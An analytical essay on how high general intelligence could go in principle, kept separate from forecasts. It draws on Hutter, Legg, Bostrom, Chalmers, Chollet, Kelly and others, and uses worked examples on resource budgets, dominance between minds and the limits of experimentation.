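# How High General Intelligence Could Go: Estimating the Ceiling Apart from Forecasts

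## What the question asks, and the words it needs

A ceiling on general intelligence, if there is one, is the best that any mind could do across a wide range of tasks, whether that mind runs on neurons, silicon or something nobody has built. Mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have written about it since the 1960s, usually while discussing when machines will overtake people and what will happen to people afterwards. How high intelligence could go is a separate question, because the answer would be the same even if nobody ever built another computer.

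Chess shows the difference between a forecast and a ceiling. Who will win next year's tournament depends on who enters, how well they prepare and whether they fall ill, but how well any mind could play depends only on the rules and on how much thinking the player can do. Every game of chess ends eventually, so in principle a player could follow every sequence of legal moves to its end and mark each final position as a win, draw or loss. The player could then work backwards, assuming that each side always picks its best move. Computer scientists call this minimax search. It finds the best result that a position allows against perfect defence, which a more intelligent player could not improve on.

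In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) uses the same example to show that a limit can exist and still be out of reach. He calls the full search computationally infeasible in our universe, though he adds that there might be enough matter to build a perfect chess player, but probably not a perfect Go player. In tic-tac-toe, by contrast, people can reach the limit by learning a perfect strategy, after which they can't improve any further.

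### Ceiling, headroom and budget

The ceiling on a task is the best performance any mind could reach under a stated resource budget. The resource budget is the computation, memory, data, time and access to the world that a comparison between minds holds fixed. Headroom is the distance between the best human performance on a task and the task's ceiling. Tic-tac-toe has no headroom. Chess has enough that computer programs have beaten every human champion for years, and nobody knows how much better than the programs a player could be.

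The word "ceiling" has no definite meaning without a budget. Suppose the task is to multiply two numbers of equal length, making them as long as possible, in one hour with pencil and paper. Writing or adding one digit takes one second. A clerk who knows only the long multiplication taught in schools can multiply two 40-digit numbers. The clerk has to write 40 rows of about 40 digits, add up those digits, and write an 80-digit answer. That takes about 3,400 steps, and an hour has 3,600 seconds. So 40 digits is a lower bound on the ceiling, meaning that the ceiling is at least that high.

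The ceiling also has an upper bound, a level it cannot exceed. The product of two 1,800-digit numbers has about 3,600 digits, and writing those down would fill the hour even for a mind that knew the answer at once. The best that anyone or anything could do with that pencil is somewhere between 40 and 1,800 digits. A better method raises the lower bound. (Anatoly Karatsuba found one in 1960 that needs fewer steps when the numbers are long.) A proof that every method needs at least a certain number of steps would bring the upper bound down. Until the two bounds meet, we can only give a range for the ceiling.

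The budget could instead be an hour with a data centre. One ordinary computer can multiply two numbers of a billion digits each well within the hour, so the lower bound under this budget is more than half a million times the upper bound with a pencil. The increase comes from the equipment and not from greater intelligence. Even the most brilliant mind possible, given a pencil, would lose to a dull one with a data centre, so anyone who compares two minds without stating what equipment each has is mostly comparing the equipment.

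Multiplication takes only time and computation, but many tasks also need outside information. A physician with a two-line description of a patient faces a lower ceiling than one who may order a blood test, because some illnesses fit the same short description. Extra thinking helps up to a point. Hutter considers an agent that speeds up while its surroundings do not. It has more time to reflect on each observation and should decide better, but he suspects there is a limit to what anyone can do with limited information. He says this is much less clear than the opposite case, in which an agent with limited computation has more data than it can process.

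### What counts as general intelligence

The ceiling on chess differs from the ceiling on general intelligence, since a mind could play perfect chess and be useless at everything else. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could only play chess.

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected psychologists' definitions of intelligence and looked for common features. Most described an individual dealing with an environment, succeeding at some goal, and learning to cope with situations that nobody could have fully anticipated. From these features, Legg and Hutter defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that observes and acts, so the definition covers rats, people, companies and programs alike. It requires no particular faculty, such as memory, language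 or abstract reasoning. Legg and Hutter treat these faculties as means of achieving goals, and allow for others that humans lack.

IQ scores can't be used to estimate the ceiling, because they only measure how people compare with one another. Testers set the average person's score at 100, no matter how far the whole group is from the best possible performance. Legg and Hutter wanted an absolute measure for this reason, since some machines might score many orders of magnitude above others.

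Legg and Hutter also object to putting resource limits into the definition, which matters for the idea of a budget. Other writers, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil, had included them. Kurzweil defined intelligence as the ability to use limited resources, including time, optimally to achieve goals. Legg and Hutter call such additions either superfluous or wrong. If limits on computation are unavoidable, every agent already works under them and the definition need not mention them. If they are avoidable, and someone discovers a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. People also don't normally judge intelligence relative to the resources behind it, so a rat with human-level abilities would not count as smarter than a human just because its brain is smaller.

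This seems right about the definition, and it is compatible with setting budgets. An agent's intelligence is what it can achieve. The ceiling is the most that *any* agent could achieve, and defining it requires a resource budget, because an agent with no limits can try every possibility. Legg and Hutter similarly note that solving a problem in the very long run might take little intelligence, since blind trial and error would eventually succeed. They use a separate term, efficiency, for intelligence per unit of computation, and call improving it a key goal of AI research. With no budget, the known top scorer on their formal measure is AIXI, a mathematical agent that no computer can run, so its score is a ceiling of a sort, but a very remote one.

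How much room there is above humans on this broad measure is an open question. Hutter thinks there is probably a lot, and sees no good argument for placing humans near the top of even the biological scale. He doubts that people are already close to the best possible achievers of goals, but says he cannot rule it out, because behaviour that once looked irrational has often turned out to make sense given the right goal.

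### Superintelligence and its three forms

Superintelligence means general intelligence far beyond the human level, but definitions differ on how far. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) defines it as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit with a petition to halt the development of superintelligence, defines it as a system that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", according to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*.

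The most demanding and most careful version comes from a group at Google DeepMind. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) require a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. They also expect the system to do it in a tenth of the time or less. They specify a date because the comparison only makes sense if the humans have a fixed resource budget. Human performance rises with better tools, and people allowed any tool could build a superintelligence and hand it the problem.

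All of these are thresholds, whereas a ceiling is the highest level of intelligence possible under a given budget. If the ceiling is below a threshold, superintelligence of that kind is impossible under that budget. If it is far above, intelligence could still increase a great deal after crossing the threshold.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A mathematician running at a thousand times normal speed, for example, would get through ten years of thinking in under four days. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing mind or organisation. An aircraft manufacturer works in a similar way on a much smaller scale, since no single engineer could design the whole aeroplane, but thousands can by dividing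 the work among teams. A quality superintelligence thinks better than humans and can do things that they in practice cannot do at all. The usual comparison is with other animals. Chimpanzees, for example, could not follow a proof in geometry even if they had more time or there were more of them.

The forms suit different tasks. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. One person running at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one. A collective gains much only when the work can be divided, and its members then have to spend time and effort communicating. The guide also suggests that a fast enough single mind could do anything a comparable collective could, at least as well. Groups bring varied knowledge and approaches, but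 a single fast mind could try different approaches one after another. Bostrom thinks the three forms differ in what he calls direct reach, the tasks each can do for itself, but have the same indirect reach, because any one of them could eventually build the other two.

Speed and numbers both increase the budget by fitting more steps of thought into the same hour. Quality is the only one of the three that gets more out of the same number of steps. A reader in the discussion thread *Bostrom flies by an issue that's very important* doubted that quality is a separate form. The reader argued that a person can carry out the steps of any computer program by hand, very slowly, so a quality superintelligence might be just a radically faster human. This objection has some force if time and paper are unlimited, but much less under a fixed budget. If two clerks write at the same speed, the one who knows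 Karatsuba's method will get further in an hour of multiplying long enough numbers.

### A short history

The modern discussion usually starts with the British mathematician I. J. Good, who in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He did not say where it would stop, and he declined to guess the principles on which the later machines would work. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He distinguished "weak" superhumanity, which only thinks faster, from "strong" superhumanity, which would be more than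 a sped-up human mind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, later pictured intelligence as a spectrum running from a mouse to Einstein and far beyond. Bostrom's 2014 book put the three forms into general use.

*From AGI to ASI*, which Legg and Hutter co-wrote, belongs to the same line of work. It treats machine intelligence as a continuum. Human-level artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, is partway along. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is further along, and AIXI is the theoretical end, which real systems can approach but never reach. Good and Vinge had described a point that machines might pass. With a continuum that has an endpoint, we can also ask how much of it lies above human level.

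### Which evidence bounds the ceiling, and from which side

Upper bounds come from mathematical and physical theory. In mathematics, no agent can outscore AIXI on Legg and Hutter's measure, and there are problems that no program can solve. Physics limits how much computation a given amount of matter and energy can perform. These bounds are firm where their assumptions hold, but they tend to be very loose. Genewein and colleagues list several, such as the speed of light and the energy needed to erase information, and concede that the list does not easily settle questions such as whether a superintelligence could cure ageing.

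Lower bounds come mostly from things that exist. A mind with a human brain's resources can do whatever a human brain has done, so human achievements set a lower bound on the ceiling. AI systems that beat people raise that bound on the tasks where they win, though often with resources that no brain has. Thought experiments about faster or more numerous minds would raise it further if those minds are possible. Genewein and colleagues use "from below" to describe extrapolating from today's systems and trends towards superintelligence. This is forecasting, and it doesn't establish a lower bound because the projected progress hasn't happened yet.

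For a few tasks, someone can work out or prove the best possible performance, so the upper and lower bounds meet, but each result covers only its own task. Conceptual argument is for settling whether "the ceiling on general intelligence" refers to one limit or to a different limit for every task, and it gives no bound in either direction.

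## Separating what a mind could do from what will happen

In arguments about superintelligence, people often run four questions together:

1. How good can thinking get?
2. What does better thinking achieve in the world?
3. What will people build, and when?
4. What will people allow?

People may doubt that a superintelligence would cure cancer for several reasons. They may believe that no mind could work out a cure from the evidence we have, or that a mind could work one out but testing it would take decades. They may also expect that nobody will build such a mind, or that regulators will never let patients take its drugs. Only the first reason is about the ceiling. Someone could hold any of the others and still think the ceiling is enormously high.

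### Mistaking one answer for another

In *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, the columnist Gautam Mukunda (2026) attacks what he sees as the AI industry's unspoken assumption that intelligence is all anyone needs. His main example is the atomic bomb. The laboratory at Los Alamos, where Robert Oppenheimer, Niels Bohr and Richard Feynman worked, accounted for 4% of the Manhattan Project's cost of almost $2 billion, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein. Plants in Tennessee and Washington that produced uranium and plutonium accounted for 80%. Oppenheimer told Congress in 1945 that the bomb could not have been built without scientists, but that scientists alone could not have built it.

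This is good evidence about what thinking achieves in the world, since a country with the physicists but without the plants would have had no bomb. But even though the physics was only 4% of the job, a much better physicist might have made a large difference, because the cost of the plants also depended on what people knew. One of the Tennessee plants enriched uranium by pushing gas through porous barriers. Later plants spun the gas in centrifuges instead and used a small fraction of the electricity. The Manhattan Project tried centrifuges and gave up on them. We can't tell from the 4% figure whether a better mind would have got them working in 1943.

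*Against the singularity hypothesis*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, is about how fast AI will improve, though readers could easily take it for an argument about how intelligent AI could become. It disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come near the human level, but he doubts they would improve that quickly. One of his reasons is that good ideas get harder to find once the easy ones have been found. American regulators approved over forty drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, after adjusting for inflation, and less than one per billion in the 2000s. Thorstad and Mukunda both cite the economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors, who found that progress in computer chips now takes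 about eighteen times the research effort it took in the early 1970s.

Thorstad's arithmetic shows that the pace of growth doesn't determine how high intelligence could go. Suppose intelligence had a unit and grew a thousandfold. This would take almost 350 years at 2% a year, or twenty years if intelligence doubled every two years. In a model of Bostrom's, where the growth rate itself keeps rising, it would take just under eighteen months. Intelligence reaches the same level in all three cases. Thorstad says that his reasons for doubting fast growth don't make it physically impossible. In his pond analogy, slow fishing suggests that the remaining fish are hard to catch, but there could still be any number of them.

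Optimists can make the same mistake in reverse, by taking fast progress as a sign of a high ceiling. Thorstad recalls a well-known 1960 model in which the world's population grew faster and faster until it became infinite in 2026. The United Nations now projects that the population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

### Chalmers's three kinds of obstacle

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) divided the possible obstacles to Good's intelligence explosion into structural, correlation and manifestation obstacles.

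Chalmers describes three structural obstacles that would stop intelligence from building on itself. There may be an upper limit to intelligence, with humans at or near it. Smarter minds may be possible, but humans may be unable to build one. Or returns may diminish, so that a 10% gain in one generation of machines leads to a 5% gain in the next, then 2.5%, and so on.

Of these, only the upper limit is a claim about the ceiling. The others could stop improvement far below it. For instance, if the gains halve each time, they add up to about 21% however many generations follow. But that is the limit of this method of improvement, and another method might go further. Chalmers similarly notes that designers who improve a system in small steps can get stuck at a local peak, where every small change makes the system worse, but they can also notice a better, quite different design and switch to it.

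A correlation obstacle arises when improving one ability does not improve others. A machine might keep getting better at programming, and at building better programmers, without improving at science, diplomacy or war. Chalmers treats the strength of the connections between abilities as an open question. This matters for general intelligence because, if the connections are weak, we could infer little about headroom in other abilities from finding a lot of it in programming.

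With manifestation obstacles, the capacity to create smarter machines exists but nobody uses it. A war or an energy shortage might get in the way, or people might not want to create such machines, or might prevent others from doing so. Chalmers thinks lack of motivation and active prevention are the most likely reasons an intelligence explosion would not happen. If he is right, the main obstacles concern what people will build and allow, and they don't change how high intelligence could go.

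He admits in a footnote that the line between a blocked capacity and an absent one is blurry. If a system fails for lack of resources, we could say it has the capacity and can't use it, or that it never had the capacity. Stating the resource budget removes this ambiguity. The clerk with the pencil lacks the capacity to multiply two numbers of a million digits each in an hour, but has the capacity to do it with unlimited time and paper.

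### Conditional questions and unlimited computers

Chalmers argues only that superintelligence will come "absent defeaters". He defines a defeater as anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. He does not count *everything* that might prevent superintelligence as a defeater, because that would make his claim true almost by definition.

We can put the question about the ceiling in the same conditional form. If a certain mind existed, and someone asked it to do a task with stated resources, and it tried, how well could it do? This sets aside who will build the mind and when, whether it will be allowed to do the task, and whether it will be motivated to. The condition must not already contain the answer, as it does in "If a mind could cure every disease, could it cure cancer?" Hutter takes roughly this approach. He agrees with Chalmers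 that disinclination is the most likely defeater, then assumes that there are no defeaters and considers only possible limits on intelligence itself.

A more drastic step is to suppose that the mind has an unlimited computer. AI alignment theorists call this unbounded analysis. The usual example is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that a chess-playing automaton on show in America must have a man inside. He was right, but part of his argument was that no pure machine could play chess, since nothing in one move determines the next. In 1950, 47 years before Deep Blue's victory, the mathematician Claude Shannon described how a machine could do it with minimax search. His description showed that a machine could play chess in principle. The remaining problem was how to play well with far less computation than the full search needs.

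If even an unlimited computer would fail to solve a problem, every real one will fail too, so the obstacle must be something other than a shortage of computation. Perhaps nobody knows what to compute, or the necessary information is missing, as with the physician who has only a two-line description of the patient. We learn much less if an unlimited computer would solve the problem, because the computation required may still be more than anyone could ever carry out.

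### What thinking needs from outside

Even a mind that has done all the thinking it usefully can may lack complementary inputs, the things other than thinking that a result needs. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, lists such inputs in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He takes the idea from economics, where an air force that has run out of planes gains nothing by hiring more pilots. He suggests similarly asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and what runs short once intelligence is plentiful.

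Amodei lists five limits on what intelligence can achieve. First, the outside world moves at its own speed, because cells take time to grow and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Second, data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them, and Amodei isn't sure that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. Third, some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict far ahead. Fourth, people impose constraints, for example through laws on clinical trials or by refusing to change their habits. Fifth, some physical laws appear to be unbreakable.

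Missing data and chaos limit what any mind could work out, so they lower the ceiling on some tasks. Slow cells delay an answer without making it worse. Laws on trials reflect what people allow, and the delays they cause don't depend on anyone's intelligence. Amodei notes that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and he thinks about two would arguably have been enough.

Amodei also expects most of these constraints to loosen over time, because more intelligent minds can find ways around them. Researchers might, for example, learn from cells in a dish what they once learned from live animals. He identifies areas where thinking is the scarce input by looking for discoveries that people could have made years earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit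 genes. They spent some of those years on experiments to learn how the system works, but the delay is still some evidence that a better mind with the same data would have made the discovery sooner.

Mukunda's account of the first aeroplane can also be read two ways. Samuel Langley had $50,000 of government money and an engine four times as powerful as the Wright brothers', but his plane fell into the Potomac. The Wrights tested as many as 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel. Mukunda rightly concludes that intelligence needs input, but the Wrights also thought of a cheap way to get that input, which I'd count as a clear example of intelligence.

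In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related distinction between intelligence and power. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment and argue that it matters more than intelligence for judging the effects of AI. People today differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, but they can alter the planet's climate because they have inherited knowledge and tools. A very intelligent system could therefore have little power if people controlled what it could reach. This argument concerns what thinking achieves and what people allow. Their prediction that AI will barely outdo trained people at forecasting and persuasion does concern the ceiling, since it implies that those two tasks leave little room for improvement.

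### A drug that takes ten years

A hypothetical drug takes ten years to develop. Researchers spend two of those years thinking and eight waiting for experiments. If the thinking took no time, the drug would arrive after eight years, which is 1.25 times as fast (10 ÷ 8).

This is a case of Amdahl's law, which engineers use to calculate how much speeding up one part of a computation speeds up the whole. If a share *p* of the work goes *s* times faster, the whole goes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. Here *p*, the share of time spent thinking, is 0.2. Thinking ten times faster gives a speed-up of 1.22, and thinking infinitely fast gives 1.25, so it would be hard to tell the two minds apart by the delivery date alone. If the project had instead needed eight years of thinking and two of experiments, the infinitely fast mind would have sped it up by a factor of 5. The mind is the same in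 both projects, so the 1.25 reflects how much time the experiments take.

Now suppose that the faster mind also chooses better experiments. The researchers have nine compounds and know that exactly one of them works. Each experiment takes a year, and the laboratory can run only one at a time. If they test the compounds one by one, they may need eight experiments, because after eight failures the ninth compound must be the right one. If the compounds don't interfere with one another, a better thinker can test mixtures instead. If a mixture of four works, the drug is one of those four, and otherwise it is one of the other five. By splitting the remaining candidates roughly in half each year, the better thinker finds the drug in at most four experiments.

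That halves the waiting. Even if the better thinker still needs two years to think, the drug arrives after six years, a speed-up of 1.67. This is a larger speed-up than the infinitely fast mind gets when it tests one compound at a time. A mind with both advantages would take four years, a speed-up of 2.5.

No mind could guarantee an answer in three experiments, because three yes-or-no results can come out in only eight ways, too few to tell nine compounds apart. Four experiments is therefore the ceiling for a mind with no reason to favour one compound over another. A mind that knew enough chemistry to rule out seven of the nine in advance would need one experiment, and if it also thought instantly, the speed-up would be tenfold.

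Mukunda says that in cancer research, intelligence might improve the hit rate of experiments but can't avoid the years that living systems take to respond. In the invented example, a better hit rate helps more than any amount of speed. Real drug development is far messier, and nobody knows how many of its experiments a better mind could do without. Amodei guesses that powerful AI could make major biological discoveries at least ten times as fast, and fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten. He is very sceptical that it could fit 100 years into one, because he thinks some experiments must follow others however good the planning is.

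### Six limits, on thinking or on acting

Genewein and colleagues separate how smart machines can get in principle from how quickly they will get smarter. They also list six fundamental limits that would apply to any superintelligence. Most of these are fairly clearly limits on either thinking or acting, though they don't sort them that way.

| Limit | What it covers | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
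| Fundamental physics | The speed of light, the energy cost of erasing information, and the most computation and memory that matter allows | Mostly thinking, though the speed of light restricts acting too |
| Real time | Experiments on organisms, economies or the weather that nobody can simulate precisely enough | Acting |
| Physical manipulation | Arrangements of matter that nothing can produce, and the time and energy that building takes | Acting |
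| Ignorance, observability and controllability | Incomplete knowledge and imprecise measurement | Both |
| Complexity theory | Problems that need an impractical amount of computation | Thinking |
| Logic | Questions that no program can answer in every case, and truths that a given set of axioms can't prove | Thinking |

The limit on real time applies only where simulation fails, so a mind that found a good enough way to simulate a liver could skip some of the experiments on livers. The limits from complexity theory can also be less restrictive in practice. They often describe the worst case, and Genewein and colleagues point out that approximate solutions frequently do well with much less computation. For example, a delivery company can't be sure of finding the shortest route through a thousand towns, but it can find one that is nearly as short.

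The list groups ignorance with lack of control, but they restrict different things. A forecaster with poor wind measurements can't say where a hurricane will land, and more thought won't supply the missing measurements. With excellent measurements, the forecaster may know where it will land and still be unable to stop it.

### Whether anyone can separate a mind from its situation

The AI researcher François Chollet rejected this separation in his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that intelligence is always tied to a particular body, environment and culture. A human brain in an octopus's body at the bottom of the sea would probably not survive for long, and a gifted child born ten thousand years ago would never have learned to read. On his view, most of our intelligence is outside our brains, in language, books, tools and other people. In *Why AI Is Harder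 Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell likewise counted the belief that intelligence is all in the brain among the fallacies of AI research. If they are right, it may make no sense to ask how capable a mind is apart from its body and surroundings.

We can accept nearly all of this and still hold the situation constant while varying the mind. Two physicians with the same patient, tests and textbooks may reach different diagnoses, and their shared situation can't explain the difference. Genewein and colleagues hold the situation constant on a larger scale when they give their tens of thousands of experts the technology of 2010. Chollet's octopus example shows that a human brain would do badly in a situation where an octopus brain does quite well, so performance there still depends on the brain.

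The objection is still partly right. The ranking of minds can change with the situation, so a ceiling in the clinic does not apply on the sea floor, and anyone who speaks of general intelligence has to say which range of situations they mean. Even a mind's speed depends on its surroundings. Hutter notes that if an agent and its environment speed up equally, only the pace of their interaction changes, and without an outside clock there is no net effect.

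We also cannot hold a culture fixed and swap minds in and out as if the two were independent. The physicians relied on years of schooling, and a newborn with a better brain could not diagnose anyone. A mind's resource budget must therefore include what it has already learned and, for an AI system, the books and websites engineers used to train it.

A capable mind also changes its situation over time. In an hour, a physician can use only the tests her clinic has, but over thirty years she might invent a new one and use it in later diagnoses. The separation is therefore clearest for short tasks. For a task that lasts decades, we can fix the resources the mind starts with, but the resources it has later will depend partly on how well it thinks.

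## Whether intelligence has one scale and a top

Asking how high intelligence could go assumes that we can rank minds by intelligence. Some critics say that we can't, and that the question therefore makes no sense. Others accept some kind of ranking but think that it has a top and that people are already close to it.

### The case against a single line

In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), better known as "The Myth of a Superhuman AI", the technology writer Kevin Kelly objects to graphs that show intelligence rising along one line from small animals to geniuses and beyond. He suggests trying to rank eight animals by intelligence, including a parrot, an octopus, a squirrel and a blue whale, but nobody has a measurement that could do this. A squirrel can remember for years where it buried several thousand acorns, which no person could, but it is poor at much else. Kelly thinks intelligence consists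 of many kinds of thinking, each with its own scale, and that each species combines them differently. He concludes that "smarter than humans" is meaningless.

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel give a more careful version of the argument in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026). They define general intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, as the ability to use information to achieve many goals in many environments. Turning that into one number would require listing the kinds of goal and environment, deciding how much each counts, and combining the results. One reasonable model might give a system a score of 3.56, and another, about as reasonable, might give it a very different score. Even the Legg-Hutter measure depends on weights that nobody has a principled way to choose.

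The decathlon has a smaller version of the same problem. Its scoring table converts results from ten events into points. Under the table in force in 1984, Daley Thompson's Olympic score equalled Jürgen Hingsen's world record. Under a new table introduced in 1985, Thompson's same results scored 15 points more than Hingsen's.

The best evidence for a single scale comes from mental tests. Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that children who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others, and later studies have found the same pattern. But the pattern has at least two possible explanations, according to *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, an essay in the newsletter Notes from the Circus. People may differ in one underlying ability. Or, as Han van der Maas and his colleagues showed with a model in 2006, separate abilities may help one another develop, so that a child who gets better at one tends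 to get better at the rest. Under either explanation, a pattern that holds among people need not hold among machines or octopuses. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that language models already beat the average person on IQ tests, which is weak evidence of what else they can do.

The same essay separates ranking things from measuring how much of something they have. Geologists rank minerals from 1 to 10 on the Mohs scale according to which scratches which. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard, so the steps don't measure amounts of hardness. The claim that a machine will be a thousand times as intelligent as a person requires amounts of intelligence, and nobody has shown that intelligence comes in amounts. To ask what the best possible performance on a task is, we only need to know which of two performances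 is better.

The blogger Scott Alexander thinks the critics demand too much of the concept. In *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), he argues that intelligence only has to exist "in the normal fuzzy way that all concepts exist". Physical fitness is fuzzy in this way. We can't say whether a champion weightlifter is fitter than a champion marathon runner, but both are clearly fitter than someone who gets out of breath on the stairs.

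### Beating another mind at everything

That comparison is an example of dominance. One mind dominates another if it does at least as well on every task that matters and better on at least one. In this invented example, three minds take three tests, each marked out of 100.

| | Proving theorems | Diagnosing patients | Planning deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind A | 90 | 80 | 85 |
| Mind B | 60 | 70 | 40 |
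| Mind C | 95 | 30 | 50 |

Mind A dominates Mind B, so A's total is higher however much each test counts. The order of B and C depends on the weights. C leads by an average of about 58 to 57 if the tests count equally, but B leads by 60 to 51 if diagnosis counts double. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection applies fully to B and C, since neither is simply more intelligent than the other.

It applies to A and C too, but less strongly. C is better at proofs, so A doesn't dominate C. But C would have the higher total only if proofs counted more than 17 times as much as each of the other tests. Someone could choose those weights, but they would need a good reason.

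"Far more intelligent than people" can have a clear meaning without a single scale. A mind that did much better than any person at every task people care about would be more intelligent however those tasks were weighted. The tasks don't need a common unit, because we would only compare performance on the same task.

Kelly expects that artificial minds will exceed us in many ways, but that "no one entity will do all we do better". He relies on an engineering rule that nothing can be best at everything, because improving one feature makes something else worse. He points out that after two hundred years of industry, no single machine beats an average person at everything the person does physically.

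Programs are easier to combine than machines. A crane that could also sew would be a worse crane, but a computer can store a chess program, a translator and a route planner, and run whichever the task needs. The chess program plays as well as before, apart from the memory the others take up and the time needed to choose between them. Kelly's rule holds under a fixed resource budget, where a specialist that devotes everything to one task should do at least as well as a generalist, so there may be no single mind that reaches the ceiling on every task. But a mind could outperform people on every task without reaching the ceiling on any of them, as long as people are far enough below it.

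Chilson and Schwitzgebel also think an all-round superintelligence is less likely than "strange intelligence", their term for a system that combines superhuman abilities with odd weaknesses. Image-recognition programs, for instance, can mislabel a picture after changes too small for a person to see. People have weaknesses too, such as falling for optical illusions, but we don't take these as proof that people lack general intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say we will probably keep some advantages over AI as long as it is built differently from us.

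That is a plausible prediction about the systems people will make, but it doesn't show that a mind without those weaknesses is impossible. Still, it shows how easily strict dominance fails, since losing on one task is enough. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence avoids this by requiring better performance in "virtually all" domains of interest. Somebody then has to judge which exceptions are unimportant, which raises some of the argument about weights again.

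### Chollet's ball

Kelly also asks why people couldn't already be at the maximum. He argues that reason is presumably finite because, as far as science knows, no physical quantity is infinite. Even if he is right, the limit could be far above human intelligence, just as the speed of light is about ten million times a cheetah's top speed.

In March 2026, François Chollet posted that intelligence is a conversion ratio with an "optimality bound", and that people wrongly think of it as something like height, which could increase without end. He compares increasing intelligence to "making the ball rounder" rather than making a tower taller. Once a ball is nearly round, further work on it makes little difference. He thinks smart people are close to the bound but not quite at it. The economist Noah Smith quotes the posts in *What will more intelligence actually do for us?*.

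The ratio comes from Chollet's 2019 definition. It is roughly the new skill a system gains, with more credit for tasks unlike any it has seen, divided by the knowledge it started with plus the experience it needed. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI*, a page about the reasoning test he designed, shortens this to the efficiency of acquiring skills on unknown tasks. If two students who know equally little about a card game reach the same standard, one after 20 games and the other after 200, the first is ten times as intelligent at learning that game by this measure.

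Chollet divides by knowledge and experience because either can produce skill without much intelligence. A program could play a video game very well by finding the closest match among a billion stored situations and copying the move, but it would be useless at any other game.

A ratio of this kind has a top, because data contain only so much information. In the laboratory with nine compounds, for example, no mind could guarantee an answer in fewer than four experiments. A researcher who halves the remaining candidates each year, and never needs more than four experiments, has therefore reached the top for this problem.

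But the laboratory could still get its answer sooner if it could run four experiments at once. It could give each compound its own combination of the four mixtures. Compound 1 might go into the first mixture only, compound 2 into the second only, compound 3 into both, and so on. Four yes-or-no results allow sixteen combinations, which is more than enough for nine compounds, so the pattern of successes would identify the right one after one year instead of four. Each experiment gives the researcher no more information than before, so the improvement comes entirely from a larger budget.

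Chollet accepts that machines will have advantages of this kind, including greater processing speed, unlimited working memory and unlimited memory with perfect recall. But he counts these as separate from intelligence and says people can mostly get them from outside tools. His claim is therefore about how much room for improvement remains when learners have the same data and aids. Even if he is right, the ceiling for a system with a data centre could be far above anything people can do.

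Hector Zenil of King's College London also proposes a scale with a top. In Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), he describes a superintelligence as a system that flawlessly picks out the key features of data and predicts whatever can be predicted. No system could do better, because only randomness would be left. People fall short of the top on Zenil's definition, whereas Chollet puts them near it, so agreeing that there is a top doesn't settle how far away it is.

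Smith suggests that how far people are from the theoretical maximum may depend on the task. They may be near it at a few things, such as finding patterns in sparse data and turning them into judgement. He finds the mathematician Terence Tao superhuman at mathematics but only as sensible as any fairly smart person about where to have lunch, a choice that may leave little room for improvement. Even if Smith is right, there would still be plenty of room for improvement in mathematics.

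### Towell's reply

In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Alex Towell agrees with Chollet that intelligence isn't a single quantity like height and that people learn impressively from few examples. He disagrees that this ability makes human intelligence nearly optimal in general.

His first argument uses the No Free Lunch theorem, under which all problem-solving methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. For example, a player might guess the third digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s after seeing the first two. There are eight possible sequences. A player who always guesses that the second digit will repeat is right in four of them, and so is a player who always guesses that it will change or who follows any other rule. One rule can do better than another only if some sequences are more likely than others.

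Towell infers that evolution made the ball round for the problems our ancestors faced and left it flat elsewhere. The theorem doesn't quite guarantee that, because it averages over all logically possible problems, most of which have no pattern, while the problems we meet come from a world with regular laws. A method that suited our ancestors might suit most of that world or only a small part of it. The theorem rules out a ball that is round in every direction, but we need other evidence to tell how round ours is in the directions that matter.

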